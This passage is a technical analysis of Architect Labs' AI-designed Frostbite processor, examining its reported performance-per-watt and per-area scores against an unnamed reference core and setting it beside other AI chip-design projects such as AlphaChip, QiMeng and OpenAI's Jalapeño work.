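People have designed compiler and hardware changes together before. Monsoon's fixed slots needed a compiler to assign them and hardware to check them, and neither was much use without the other. The agents' advantage is therefore more likely to be how many such changes they can try than an ability to find kinds of change that people cannot.

Architect Labs could support its claim by naming the features besides work stealing that surprised it. It could also give several experienced architects the same programs and tools and ask them to design an interaction-net processor without seeing Frostbite. If they missed features that account for much of Frostbite's efficiency, that would be good evidence that the agents had found something hard to discover. If most of them arrived at similar tiles, local memories and queues, the agents' main contribution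 would be any savings in time and money.

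## What the benchmarks measured and found

Architect Labs compared one Frostbite quad with one conventional core. Faisal reports that the quad, including its four L3 cache nodes, covers 0.792 mm² and the conventional core 0.895 mm², so the quad is about 12 percent smaller. The comparison covers all 25 test programs, and TechSpot notes that every power figure comes from models.

### How to read a score

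Performance per watt is work per joule, because performance is work per second and a watt is one joule per second. A score of 4.59 therefore means that the reference core uses 4.59 times as much energy as Frostbite for the same task, however long each takes.

To estimate energy before a chip exists, engineers usually simulate the circuit running a program and count how often each wire switches between 0 and 1. They multiply each count by the energy of one switch and add the energy lost to leakage. If the model overstates all energy by 20 percent for both processors, the ratio between them stays the same, but an error that affects only one processor changes the score. The network between Frostbite's tiles is a likely source of such an error, since a single core has no equivalent.

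### The reference core

Architect Labs describes the reference core as a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU", while Downing calls it an in-order core. Both are right, because a dual-issue core is superscalar even if it starts instructions in program order. Intel's original Pentium of 1993 was also a dual-issue, in-order design. But readers who saw only Architect Labs' description could easily picture one of the large out-of-order cores in today's laptops and servers.

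"Silicon-proven" means that working chips already contain the core. Architect Labs still estimated the core's power with a model. This is reasonable because a measurement from a real chip might include power drawn by circuits outside the core, and it would not share any errors with the estimate for Frostbite.

The company says it can't name the core for legal reasons. This is plausible, because licences for commercial processor designs often restrict the publication of benchmark results. Without the name, outsiders can't run the same programs on the same core, which would be the easiest way to check its figure in each ratio.

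Earlier simulations have also compared several small units with fewer large ones. In 2021 estimates listed in Intel's *Performance Index*, four of Intel's new small cores delivered 80 percent more performance than two older Skylake cores running four threads, and used less power. At the same throughput as the Skylake cores, they used 80 percent less power. The same small cores therefore had an advantage in performance per watt of somewhat more than 1.8 times in the first comparison and 5 times in the second.

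A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, and the energy of each switch depends on the square of the voltage. Lowering the reference core's voltage by 20 percent would cut its switching energy by 36 percent. If nothing else changed, Frostbite's lead would fall from 4.59 times to about 2.9 times, although the reference core would also run more slowly. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot gives the voltages used in the comparison, so it is hard to know whether each processor was running near its most efficient setting.

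### The scores

Frostbite did better than the reference core on every program. Its scores for performance per watt ranged from 1.15 for Fibonacci to 23.12 for 2D convolution, which filters an image. The averages depend a good deal on which programs they include:

| Programs | Number | Average performance per watt, relative to the reference core |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 4.59 |
| Search set | 10 | 6.02 |
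| Held-out set | 15 | 3.83 |
| All except convolution | 24 | 4.29 |
| Held-out set except convolution | 14 | 3.37 |
| All except convolution and Fibonacci | 23 | 4.54 |

Architect Labs reported the first three averages, and the others can be calculated from those and the two individual scores. Faisal and PC Format also give an average of 8.77 for performance per area.

These are geometric means, the usual way to average ratios. The geometric mean of 25 scores is the 25th root of their product. If Frostbite were four times as efficient as the reference core on one program and a quarter as efficient on another, each core would average 2.125 times the efficiency of the other under an ordinary average. The geometric mean is 1 whichever core is the baseline. Intel also used a geometric mean for the 19 percent average improvement it reported for its larger 2021 core at the same clock frequency.

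The three reported averages agree with each other. Ten scores that average 6.02 and 15 that average 3.83 give:

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

An ordinary weighted average of the same two figures would be 4.71. This check shows that the company combined the two sets correctly, but not that the individual scores are correct.

Removing convolution lowers the overall average by about 7 percent, so the headline figure doesn't depend on one exceptional result. Convolution has a larger effect on the held-out set, where including it raises the average from 3.37 to 3.83. Removing both convolution and Fibonacci leaves the overall average almost unchanged, because convolution's high result and Fibonacci's low one largely offset each other.

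A geometric mean gives every program equal weight, but real users run some programs more than others. If a user's reference core used 100 joules on Fibonacci for every joule on convolution, Frostbite would cut that user's energy bill by only 14 percent, even though its geometric mean on those two programs is about 5.2. A user with the opposite mix would save 95 percent. The average is a fair summary of the 25 programs, but a customer with one main workload needs the score for that workload.

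The announcement's abstract gives only the 4.59 figure and mentions that the 25 programs include 15 "held out until the final evaluation", so a quick reader could mistake 4.59 for the result on unseen programs. Downing's summary line and TechSpot both highlight the lower 3.83, which is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on a similar new program.

### What the ratios imply about speed and power

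Neither ratio gives Frostbite's speed directly, but together with the areas they are enough to calculate it. Performance per area is speed divided by area, so multiplying it by the ratio of the areas gives the speed:

8.77 × 0.792/0.895 ≈ 7.8

The quad would therefore run the programs about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core, on average. Dividing that by the performance per watt gives the power:

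7.8/4.59 ≈ 1.7

So the quad draws about 1.7 times as much power while it runs, but finishes so much sooner that it uses far less energy. Here is how that would look for a task that takes the reference core 10 milliseconds at 100 milliwatts, two figures chosen only for illustration:

| | Reference core | Frostbite quad |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 ms | 1.29 ms |
| Power | 100 mW | 169 mW |
| Energy | 1.00 mJ | 0.22 mJ |
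| Power per square millimetre | 112 mW | 213 mW |

The calculation assumes that the 8.77 and the 4.59 cover the same programs and that the 8.77 uses the two areas Faisal reported. If so, dividing the averages gives an exact result, because the ratio of two geometric means is the geometric mean of the ratios. The last row shows that Frostbite would produce almost twice as much heat per square millimetre. That is unlikely to be a problem for a single quad, but it could limit how many quads can run side by side at full speed.

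A speed-up of 7.8 is surprisingly large for four tiles, since it makes each tile nearly twice as fast as the whole reference core. Frostbite's slow clock makes this even more surprising. The small cores in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a 7-nanometre phone chip from 2019, ran at about 1.8 GHz. To be nearly twice as fast as a core with that clock, a 500 MHz tile would have to do about seven times as much work per cycle. That would be remarkable, because a dual-issue core can already start two instructions per cycle.

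A simpler explanation is that the comparison ran the reference core at a much lower clock speed, or counted cycles instead of seconds. With equal clocks, each tile would need to do only about twice as much per cycle as the reference core. But if the reference core ran at 1.8 GHz and the quad at 500 MHz, the core would be 3.6 times as fast as the comparison assumed. Frostbite's lead would shrink from 7.8 times to about 2.2 times in speed, and from 8.77 times to 2.4 times in performance per area.

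Faisal gives two clock speeds for Frostbite, 800 MHz at synthesis and 500 MHz in the final layout, but doesn't specify which one the scores use. If they use 800 MHz, the final layout's performance per area would be about 5.5 instead of 8.77, and its speed would be 4.9 times the reference core's. Performance per watt would change much less, so its figure of 4.59 is more reliable than the 8.77 until Architect Labs publishes the clock speeds used for the scores.

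### Parallelism does not explain the best and worst scores

If Frostbite's efficiency came mainly from doing many rewrites at once, the programs with the most parallelism should score highest. Convolution fits this pattern. Filtering a 64 × 64 image with a 3 × 3 filter produces 4,096 independent output pixels. Each needs nine multiplications and eight additions, or 69,632 operations in all. The additions can run in pairs, so the longest chain is one multiplication followed by four additions. Ignoring the work of copying pixels, an average of about 14,000 operations could run at each of the five steps.

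Fibonacci doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the lowest score of all even though it too seems to have far more parallel work than a quad can use. Its place in the recursive group suggests that it uses the textbook method, in which the function calls itself twice to find the two previous numbers and adds them. Finding the 20th Fibonacci number this way takes 21,891 calls, but the longest chain of nested calls is only 20. The two calls at each stage don't need each other's results, so they can run in parallel.

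Four tiles need only modest parallelism. The five-queens search averages about 12 ready pairs, which could keep four rewriting units busy at least 80 percent of the time. Thousands of ready pairs add little beyond that, so they can't account for the 20-fold difference between convolution and Fibonacci.

A better explanation is the work each program requires of a conventional core. Fibonacci does almost nothing except call functions and add small numbers. It needs very little data, which the reference core can keep in its registers and nearest cache. Most of Frostbite's average energy saving comes from memory, so there is less to save here. The interaction net also has to copy the input for the two calls and build a new piece of net for each one. On ordinary processors, that kind of work made Inpla about 15 times slower than Standard ML at computing a Fibonacci number on one thread. Given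 that slowdown, a score slightly above 1 is a good result for the hardware, but the lead would disappear if Frostbite's real power were 15 percent higher than the model's.

Convolution's score of 23.12 is harder to explain because it seems too high. In the energy breakdown described earlier, memory and instruction handling used 84 percent of the reference core's energy. Eliminating that use alone would make a processor 6.25 times as efficient, well short of 23.12. The breakdown is an average over 20 programs, and convolution may use energy differently. But Frostbite probably also saves a lot of the remaining 16 percent, for instance by finishing sooner and so losing less energy to leakage.

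The software could also have affected the convolution score. Many cores have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once and suit convolution well. If the reference core has them but its compiler didn't use them, the core would have fetched and decoded several times as many instructions as necessary. Publishing the compiler settings and the reference core's instruction count for convolution would show whether this happened. Even if the convolution score turned out to be much too high, correcting it would lower the geometric mean of 4.59 only slightly, because convolution is just one of the programs included.

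The effect of parallelism should show more clearly in performance per area than in performance per watt. When a program keeps only one tile busy, the other three power down and use little energy, so performance per watt may hardly fall, but the idle tiles still take up space. If all four tiles normally share the work equally, leaving three idle would cut performance per area to a quarter, from 8.77 to about 2.2. Separate figures for programs such as SHA-256 and Huffman coding would therefore be useful. Faisal and TechSpot don't give scores for the other 23 programs, and without them nobody can calculate an average for each of the five groups.

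### Why the search set scored higher

Frostbite's average on the search set is 1.57 times its average on the held-out set. This is probably partly because the agents tuned the design to the ten programs they were allowed to use, and partly because the two sets contain different programs.

Slight tuning could produce the whole gap. Architect Labs kept 37 of the agents' ideas, and if each one helped the search programs 1.2 percent more than it helped the others, the combined advantage would be about 56 percent (1.012³⁷ ≈ 1.56). An agent could easily keep such changes without noticing any bias, because it would see only that the search programs had improved.

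The balance of the five groups explains very little. The search set has a larger share of parallel programs, which might be expected to score well, but it also has a larger share of sequential ones. The table below gives each group a made-up score that applies equally to both sets:

| Group | Assumed score | Search programs | Held-out programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Staged | 4 | 2 | 5 |
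| Sequential | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Branching | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recursive | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Resulting average | | 4.04 | 3.77 |

Under these assumptions, the search set is only 7 percent ahead. Other assumptions change the result, but the balance of groups could produce the full 57 percent gap only if sequential programs were among those Frostbite runs best and staged programs among those it runs worst, which would be strange for a machine built to do many things at once.

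Programs within a group can still differ a lot, and the recursive group is probably an example. Fibonacci is in the held-out set, while N queens, whose branching search suits interaction nets, is in the search set. Matrix multiplication, also in the search set, resembles convolution and may have scored very highly too. Even if it matched convolution's 23.12, the other nine programs in the search set would average 5.2. The held-out programs without convolution average 3.4, so the gap would be almost as large as before.

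Luck could also explain the gap, since there are so few programs. The scores vary so widely that randomly dividing the programs into sets of ten and 15 would produce a gap of at least 1.57 times in roughly one case out of seven, with the smaller set ahead in about half of those. This estimate assumes the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve and infers their spread from the highest and lowest. The gap alone is therefore only moderate evidence of tuning. The case for tuning is stronger because the agents chose changes by their effect on the search set, which normally produces some.

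Architect Labs could separate these causes by running an early version of the design on both sets. For example, if that version scored 2.0 on the search set and 1.8 on the held-out set, the search score would already have been 1.11 times the held-out score before most of the tuning. Later changes would have multiplied the search score by 3.0 and the held-out score by 2.1, increasing that ratio by a factor of 1.41. The agents' saved branches should make this test fairly easy to run.

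Tuning is a weakness in a general-purpose processor but can be an advantage in a custom one, because the customers Architect Labs hopes to attract would want the agents to fit the design to their own workload as closely as possible. For them, the 6.02 figure is closer to what the method might achieve. The 3.83 figure is a better starting point for judging whether Frostbite would suit programs the agents had never seen.

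## How to test whether the gains hold in real chips and against other processors

Architect Labs could answer many open questions about Frostbite's scores before anyone makes a chip, by rerunning its simulations against other processors and with larger programs. *Closed-Loop Design Execution* (2026), a chapter of an online Harvard textbook, explains how to keep such comparisons fair. In its example, engineers comparing three cache sizes keep everything else the same, including the software, manufacturing process, voltage and temperature. They also rerun the baseline with the same tools and choose their statistical test before seeing any results.

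A reviewer would probably start with the reference core, because it affects all 25 scores.

### A wide out-of-order core

Small in-order cores like the reference core are hard to beat on efficiency, though TechSpot's description of it as modest is true of its speed. In 2011 Arm compared its dual-issue, in-order Cortex-A7 with its larger, out-of-order Cortex-A15, which runs the same software. On the Dhrystone benchmark, the A15 was 1.9 times as fast, but the A7 was 3.5 times as energy-efficient.

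Larger cores usually do worse per unit of area too. A rule of thumb named after Intel's Fred Pollack holds that a core's speed grows with the square root of its area, so a core four times as large is only about twice as fast. The table applies that rule and Arm's energy ratio to Frostbite's reported averages:

| Frostbite's lead in | Over the reference core | Over a core twice as fast, with 4 times the area and 3.5 times the energy per task |
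|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Performance per area | 8.77 | 17.5 |
| Performance per watt | 4.59 | 16.1 |

Comparing Frostbite with a wide core could therefore improve both of its published ratios while reducing its lead in speed. If Architect Labs had wanted the largest possible efficiency figure, a wide core might have been a better comparison.

The widest cores now on sale differ from the A15 in ways that could change this. NVIDIA built its Olympus core for maximum single-thread speed. Cozma and Lam (2026) report in *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* that Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle and has six 128-bit vector units. If every unit can multiply and add four 32-bit numbers at once, the core can do 24 multiply-adds per cycle. Filtering the 64 × 64 image from the earlier example takes 36,864 multiply-adds, so Olympus would need at least 1,536 cycles. A Frostbite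 quad that does one arithmetic operation per tile per cycle would need at least 17,408 cycles.

Vector instructions also save energy on fetching and decoding, so Olympus could use less energy than a small core without vector units on a program like convolution, even if each of its instructions uses more. On sequential programs, Olympus would probably use more energy than the small core. It should finish them quickly, but much of its out-of-order hardware would use energy even though there was nothing to run in parallel.

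The size of the test programs also matters. Each Olympus core has a 2-megabyte L2 cache. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the memory cells for that cache alone would cover about 0.45 mm², more than half the area of a quad. Small programs would leave most of the cache unused, which would exaggerate Frostbite's lead in performance per area.

Outside tests confirm that Olympus is fast, but they did not measure its efficiency. Cozma and Lam report that Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix tested Vera, NVIDIA's server chip with 88 Olympus cores, in May 2026. Its average score was 10 percent higher than that of AMD's EPYC 9575F. NVIDIA decided which programs Larabel could run and did not let him monitor power or clock speed, so performance per watt cannot be calculated from his results.

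Testers could legally name an open-source reference core, and anyone could run the same tools on it. FURSOY's *fursoy-cpu* is an open-source out-of-order core with vector instructions that can boot Linux. It is less refined than a commercial core and would be easier to beat than Olympus, but outsiders could check every number. Ariane, an in-order core from ETH Zurich, is also open, and researchers have measured its energy use in a real chip. Testing Frostbite against both would show how much its lead depends on the type of core.

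### A cluster of small cores

A quad has four tiles, so another fair comparison would be with several small cores running a program divided into threads. If the program divides perfectly, four cores do four times as much work per second as one but also use four times the power and area, so performance per watt and performance per unit of area stay the same.

A cluster can gain energy efficiency by running more slowly. On a program that divides perfectly, two cores at half the clock speed do as much work as one at full speed. The slower clock may let them run at a lower voltage, and the 20 percent reduction considered earlier would again cut Frostbite's lead in performance per watt to about 2.9 times. Frostbite's lead in performance per area would double to about 17.5 times, because the two slow cores take up twice the area to do the same work.

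Threads add overhead that could shift the result back towards Frostbite, because the cores have to divide the work, wait for each other and keep their caches coherent. A single core doesn't have this overhead, so testing Architect Labs' argument that interaction nets avoid much of it requires a comparison with a cluster.

The original SPLASH-2 programs for FFT, radix sort and LU, written for processors that share memory, can already run on several threads. Architect Labs could run them on one, two, four and eight reference cores, at several voltages, and plot energy against speed for both designs. Frostbite would have a clear advantage wherever it used less energy than any cluster that finished in the same time.

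### Larger problems

Architect Labs made its versions of those three programs 64 times smaller because the regular sizes were unsuitable for exploratory work. This was reasonable, since a matrix with 64 times as many entries takes about 512 times as many operations to factor. An LU simulation that takes one minute at the reduced size would take eight and a half hours at the original size. But a final evaluation needs far fewer runs than a search through dozens of ideas.

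When Steven Woo and colleagues described SPLASH-2 in 1995, they gave default sizes of 65,536 points for the FFT, about a million numbers for radix sort and a 512 × 512 matrix for LU. The table shows how much space the data takes if each number uses 32 bits, as in Vine:

| Program | Default size | Data | Reduced size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 65,536 points | 512 KB | 1,024 points | 8 KB |
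| Radix sort | 1,048,576 numbers | 4 MB | 16,384 numbers | 64 KB |
| LU | 512 × 512 matrix | 1 MB | 64 × 64 matrix | 16 KB |

The FFT and radix sort usually write their results into a second array, which doubles these figures. An interaction net might double them again, because HVM2's format uses 64 bits for a node that holds one number and a link to the next. The reduced programs would then need 32 KB for the FFT, 256 KB for radix sort and 32 KB for LU.

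Whether that fits in Frostbite's local memories depends on their size, which Faisal does not give. If each tile had 16 KB, the quad's 64 KB could hold the FFT or LU data, but radix sort would also need the L3 cache. At the default sizes, the same calculation gives 2 MB each for the FFT and LU, and 16 MB for radix sort. A quad made entirely of memory cells could hold only about 3.7 MB, so radix sort would have to use main memory. The FFT or LU data would fit only if memory cells covered more than half of the quad.

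The reduced programs also suit the reference core. For comparison, Arm's Cortex-A55, a small in-order phone core, can have up to 64 KB of L1 data cache and 256 KB of L2. Most of the reduced data would fit in those caches, so neither processor would often need main memory.

Larger programs would probably reduce Frostbite's lead in performance per watt, because they use main memory more. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that reading 64 bits from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with about 10 from an 8-kilobyte cache. That energy is the same for any processor that makes the same request. Suppose the reference core uses 100 units of energy on a task and Frostbite uses 21.8, and both need another 50 for main memory. Frostbite's lead falls from about 4.6 times to 2.1. If its nets take twice as much space, so that it needs 100 units for main memory instead of 50,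 the lead is only about 1.2 times.

Frostbite could still get faster. A simple in-order pipeline stops completely when a load misses its L1 cache (nand2mario, 2026, *Building z86*). While a Frostbite tile waits for main memory, it could rewrite another active pair, if it has one whose data is nearby.

The best test would run each program at several sizes, from the reduced version to the original, and plot the energy per operation. A sudden rise would mark the size at which the data no longer fit in a level of memory. The plot would also show whether the reference core has more cache than the small programs need. If unused cache makes up half of that core's 0.895 mm², removing it would cut Frostbite's lead in performance per area from 8.77 times to about 4.4 times.

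### Equally good code

Since the agents also tuned Frostbite's compiler, a fair comparison requires tuning the reference core's code with similar care. C code can run several times slower when compiled without optimization, and reorganizing a program such as matrix multiplication to reuse data in the cache can speed it up by a similar factor.

Cycle counts are a simple way to find poor code. In the convolution example, a dual-issue core without vector instructions might load one pixel and do one multiply-add per cycle, which would take at least 36,864 cycles. If the compiler kept writing partial sums to memory and reading them back, the core might need ten instructions per multiply-add, or at least 184,320 cycles. With 128-bit vector instructions, the minimum could be as low as 9,216. A reviewer could therefore tell roughly which kind of code the reference core ran from its cycle count.

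In Frostbite's energy breakdown, handling instructions accounts for 27 percent of the reference core's energy. If vector instructions cut the core's instruction count to a quarter, they would save three quarters of this energy and reduce Frostbite's lead from 4.59 times to about 3.7. If wider loads also halved the energy the core spends on memory, the lead would be about 2.4 times.

Only some of the programs would benefit this much. Convolution and matrix multiplication suit vector instructions well, while Huffman coding and the recursive Fibonacci program do not. If better code halved the reference core's energy on eight of the 25 programs and changed nothing on the others, the average lead would fall to about 3.7 times.

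Architect Labs could publish the source code and compiler settings for both processors, then compare the processors in two ways. One comparison would use straightforward versions of each program to show the performance an ordinary programmer might get. The other would use the best available version for each processor, including tuned libraries. The company could even let its agents optimize the reference core's code for as long as they worked on Frostbite's compiler. If Frostbite still led, that would be much stronger evidence that the gains come from its hardware.

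### How accurate the power estimates are

A formula sums up how engineers estimate power from switching and leakage:

P = αCV²f + VI

The first term is the power used in switching. C is the electrical capacitance of the wires and gates (how much charge they need for each volt), V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the average number of times per cycle that a wire goes from 0 to 1. The second term is the power lost to leakage, where I is the leakage current. For example, a wire with a capacitance of 2 femtofarads at 0.75 volts uses about 1.1 femtojoules each time it goes up to 1 and back to 0. At 500 MHz, with α at 0.1, it draws 56 nanowatts, so a million such wires draw 56 milliwatts.

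Each number in the formula can be wrong. Before layout, the tools must estimate wire lengths and therefore capacitance. Test data with many zeros can make α too low. RTL simulation also misses glitches, in which a gate switches back and forth before settling because its inputs arrive at slightly different times. Leakage rises quickly with temperature, so a processor simulated at 25 °C can look better than the same processor at 85 °C.

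Tests against real chips show roughly how far off power estimates can be. In 2009 Sheng Li and colleagues tested McPAT, a model that estimates power from a processor's general plan, on four commercial processors. Its totals were 11 to 23 percent below the published figures. If Frostbite's power were underestimated by 23 percent and the reference core's by 11 percent, Frostbite's lead would fall from 4.59 times to about 4.0 times. An estimate based on a finished layout should be more accurate than McPAT's because it uses the actual gates and wires.

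Ordinary modelling errors are unlikely to remove most of the average lead, but a large error in one part of Frostbite could reduce it more. For example, the network and schedulers account for 26 percent of Frostbite's estimated energy. If they used twice as much as estimated, the lead would fall to about 3.6 times.

The Frostbite comparison is sounder in one way than Architect Labs' earlier comparison for its Redwood accelerator, because the company modelled both processors, which lets some errors cancel. R&D World reports that for Redwood, the company used measurements from an FPGA running at 250 MHz to estimate performance on a Samsung 8-nanometre process. It then compared the estimate with measurements of a real NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, so any error in the model directly affected the result.

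An independent group could check the estimates by running another company's power software on both layouts, with the same voltage, temperature and input data. Architect Labs could also test the reference core's half of the ratio on real hardware now, since working chips already contain that core. It could measure the power one of those chips uses while running the 25 programs, subtract the power it uses when the core is idle, and compare the result with its model.

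### Which clock the scores use

If the scores are based on the 800 MHz clock from synthesis, Frostbite's lead in performance per area falls to about 5.5 times in the final layout, as calculated earlier. If they are based on 500 MHz, the lead needs no correction, and an improved layout that reached 800 MHz at the same size would raise it to about 14 times.

Clock speed has a smaller effect on performance per watt, mainly through leakage. Leakage continues until the task ends, so a task that takes 1.6 times as long loses 1.6 times as much energy to it. If leakage made up 10 percent of Frostbite's energy at 800 MHz, running at 500 MHz would raise total energy by 6 percent and lower the lead from 4.59 to about 4.3 times. If leakage made up 30 percent, the lead would fall to about 3.9 times.

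The final layout could also have longer wires than those assumed during synthesis, which would raise the switching energy. Performance per watt should therefore be calculated from the layout too, even if clock speed matters little.

This is one of the easiest questions for Architect Labs to settle. For each program, it would need to publish the number of cycles both processors took, their clock speeds and the design stage the power figures came from. Readers could then calculate how fast each processor ran each program.

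### The rest of the computer

A quad or a core is only part of a computer, which also needs main memory, a memory controller, and connections to storage and other devices. Memory can use a lot of power even in an efficient system. Cozma and Lam report NVIDIA's figure of about 50 watts for the memory attached to a Vera chip, or roughly 0.6 watts for each of its 88 cores.

The energy used by each memory access would reduce Frostbite's lead, as in the example above. But memory also draws power whenever it is on, and a faster processor lets the system turn it off sooner. Suppose this standby power adds 25 units of energy per task to the reference core's 100. Frostbite finishes 7.8 times sooner, so standby power would add only 3.2 units to its 21.8. Its energy lead would rise from 4.59 to 5.0 times. A server that is always on would get this saving only if another task could start immediately.

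Frostbite also has to respond to interrupts, which are signals from devices such as a keyboard or a network card. A conventional core can stop between two instructions, save its registers and handle the signal. In an interaction net, several tiles may be halfway through different rewrites when the signal arrives. The simplest solution might be to queue the signal as a new active pair, but it would then have to wait its turn. If a tile does 50 million rewrites a second and 1,000 pairs are already waiting, the delay is 20 microseconds. A separate queue for urgent pairs would shorten the delay but take up chip area.

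Debugging would be easier in some ways, because confluence rules out the bugs in conventional threaded programs that depend on the order in which threads run. But programmers could no longer step through a program one instruction at a time, because many rewrites happen at once. Faults caused by a full queue could still depend on timing and might be hard to reproduce.

A program with no memory addresses cannot read another program's data by guessing where it is, but shared hardware can still leak information. If one program is encrypting a message, a program on the next tile could measure how often the two tiles take work from each other and so detect when its neighbour is busy. If that pattern depends on the secret key, it could reveal something about the key. To prevent this, the operating system might have to stop tiles from sharing work between programs that do not trust each other, which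 would leave some tiles idle.

These features would add area and use some energy, but a comparison that counts only the reference core also leaves out many of them. A good test would run the 25 programs under an operating system on both processors, with interrupts arriving and other programs running, and measure the energy the whole system uses. nand2mario's z86, an out-of-order x86 processor on an FPGA, can already start Windows 98, Windows NT 4.0 and Linux. If Frostbite could start a comparable operating system of its own, this would show that the design can do the ordinary work of a general-purpose processor.

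### What Architect Labs plans to do

Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with more processors. It also plans a public FPGA service, which would let outsiders try new programs and problems much larger than a simulator can handle in a reasonable time. These tests could also show whether the tiles ever get stuck when their queues are full.

An FPGA cannot show how much power a 7-nanometre chip would use or how fast the chip's clock would run. The FPGA's cycle counts can also mislead, because FPGA designs usually run slowly while main memory keeps its normal speed. A memory delay of 100 nanoseconds lasts 15 cycles at 150 MHz but 50 cycles at 500 MHz. Programs that often use main memory would therefore seem to need fewer cycles than they would on a real chip, unless Architect Labs added an artificial delay.

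The planned release of the RTL and the instruction set would allow stronger tests. Outsiders could run Frostbite and an open-source core through the same design tools with the same settings. They would not need a factory's confidential data, because Arizona State University and Arm have published ASAP7, a model of a typical 7-nanometre process for research. Its results would not exactly match a real factory's, but they would give an independent estimate of the ratio between the two designs. Researchers could also change the number of tiles or the size of their memories to see which features save energy.

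Only the planned tapeouts can replace the estimates with measurements. If a test chip gave the quad its own power supply, engineers could measure its energy use separately from the rest of the chip's. Running programs that stress different parts of the quad would then help them find errors in the model. For example, if only the programs that move a lot of work between tiles used more energy than predicted, the network would be the likely cause. They could then correct the model, revise the circuit and check both with the next chip.

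A working chip alone might not settle the comparison. *Examining Soft Machines' Architecture* (Cutress, 2016) described a startup that announced a new processor architecture, VISC, in 2014. Soft Machines had made a 28-nanometre chip that ran at 500 MHz, yet the company's performance claims still raised questions two years later. Intel bought the company in 2016, and no VISC product followed. Architect Labs could make its own results more convincing by publishing the predicted speed and energy use for each of the 25 programs before the factory delivers the chip, then having an outside laboratory measure both.

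## Frostbite compared with other processors designed by AI

Frostbite is one of several recent projects in which AI designed part or all of a processor. In most of the others, people had already decided what the processor would do, and the AI improved an existing circuit or worked out how to build a new one. The result is usually easier to check when people decide more of the design in advance.

### Two earlier projects

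In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. People supplied the finished circuit, and the system chose only where the blocks went. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip first trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, and has placed more of the chip with each new TPU generation.

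In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, often did better than AlphaChip. Google replied in 2024 that the group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped too soon. AlphaChip's use in several generations of TPUs is good evidence that its layouts work, but outsiders can't test whether another method would have done better because Google's designs are private. Architect Labs' comparison with an unnamed core is similarly hard for outsiders to check.

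Also in 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners generated a 32-bit processor for the RISC-V instruction set in under five hours. *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* reports that they had the chip made, tested it in a small Linux computer and found it about as fast as Intel's i486 from 1989. The chip ran at 300 MHz, at least three times the clock speed of any i486, so it did much less work per cycle.

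The system inferred a circuit from examples of inputs and correct outputs, much like working out the design of an adder from a long list of sums, and was not a language model. This method makes errors hard to rule out. A circuit that went wrong only once in ten trillion cycles would pass almost any test, but at 300 MHz it would produce an error about every nine hours. The group's later QiMeng project produced a superscalar processor, which the researchers compared in 2025 with Arm's Cortex-A53, a small phone core.

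Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* quotes the researchers' claim that their system "discovered the von Neumann architecture from scratch", meaning a way of arranging control, arithmetic and memory. Architect Labs was not the first to credit an AI with discovering an architecture. But the Chinese system's examples followed the RISC-V rules, so people had already chosen the instruction set, and the architecture it found was the standard one.

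### Evolving parts of a conventional core

In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) used language models to improve three kinds of mechanism inside a conventional core. A prefetcher predicts which data a program will need and loads it early. A cache replacement policy determines what to discard when a cache is full. A branch predictor predicts which way the program will go at a decision point, so that the core can start on the next instructions.

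A human architect supplies a starting design, a goal, limits on area and power, and a set of recorded program runs for tuning. In each round, the system picks an earlier design and gives the model that design's code, score and details such as the number of cache misses. The model writes a changed version. If the version doesn't work or exceeds the limits, the system rejects it. Otherwise, the system simulates it and records its score. After a set number of rounds, the best design is tested on programs that weren't used for tuning.

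The evolved designs beat the best published ones that the researchers tested:

| Part | Best published design tested | Gain on one core | Gain on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefetcher for the L1 cache | MLOP | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Prefetcher for the L2 cache | SPP+PPF | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Cache replacement | Mockingjay | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers made performance per watt the goal for branch prediction. The resulting predictor was 2.4 percent slower than TAGE-SC-L, a leading design, but took up about a tenth of the area and used 4.6 percent less power, so performance per watt improved by only about 2 percent. A search for speed alone would have rejected this design, so the researchers' choice of goal had a large influence on what the AI found.

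The limits on area and power also mattered because, without them, the search could raise its score simply by adding memory. The evolved L1 prefetcher needed 3.7 percent more area than MLOP, a modest increase for its gain. Most of the designs combined known mechanisms in new ways, much as Frostbite appears to.

*ArchAgent v2* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind. In under a month, the first ArchAgent found cache replacement policies that raised speed by 0.9 percent on a standard set of single-core programs and by 5.3 percent on recordings of Google's multicore workloads. Its developers call it a first, and Kypriotis and colleagues say the same of their own system.

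Prefetching, cache replacement and branch prediction are unusually safe for an AI to experiment with, because a bad guess slows the program but doesn't change its answer. When a branch predictor is wrong, the core discards the work it did on the wrong path and continues on the right one. Frostbite's agents rarely had this protection. For example, a mistake in the circuit that joins two wires after a rewrite could make the program give a wrong answer or never finish.

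### OpenAI's changes to its own chip and AMD's

On 18 November 2026, the day Architect Labs announced Frostbite, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. It describes changes that OpenAI's models made to circuits in AMD processors and in Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running its models.

People did much of the design work on Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom helped with connectivity and other areas. OpenAI calls the chip a "blank-slate design", meaning it did not adapt an older AI accelerator. Shilov's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) reported that development took nine months and that the companies disclosed few details.

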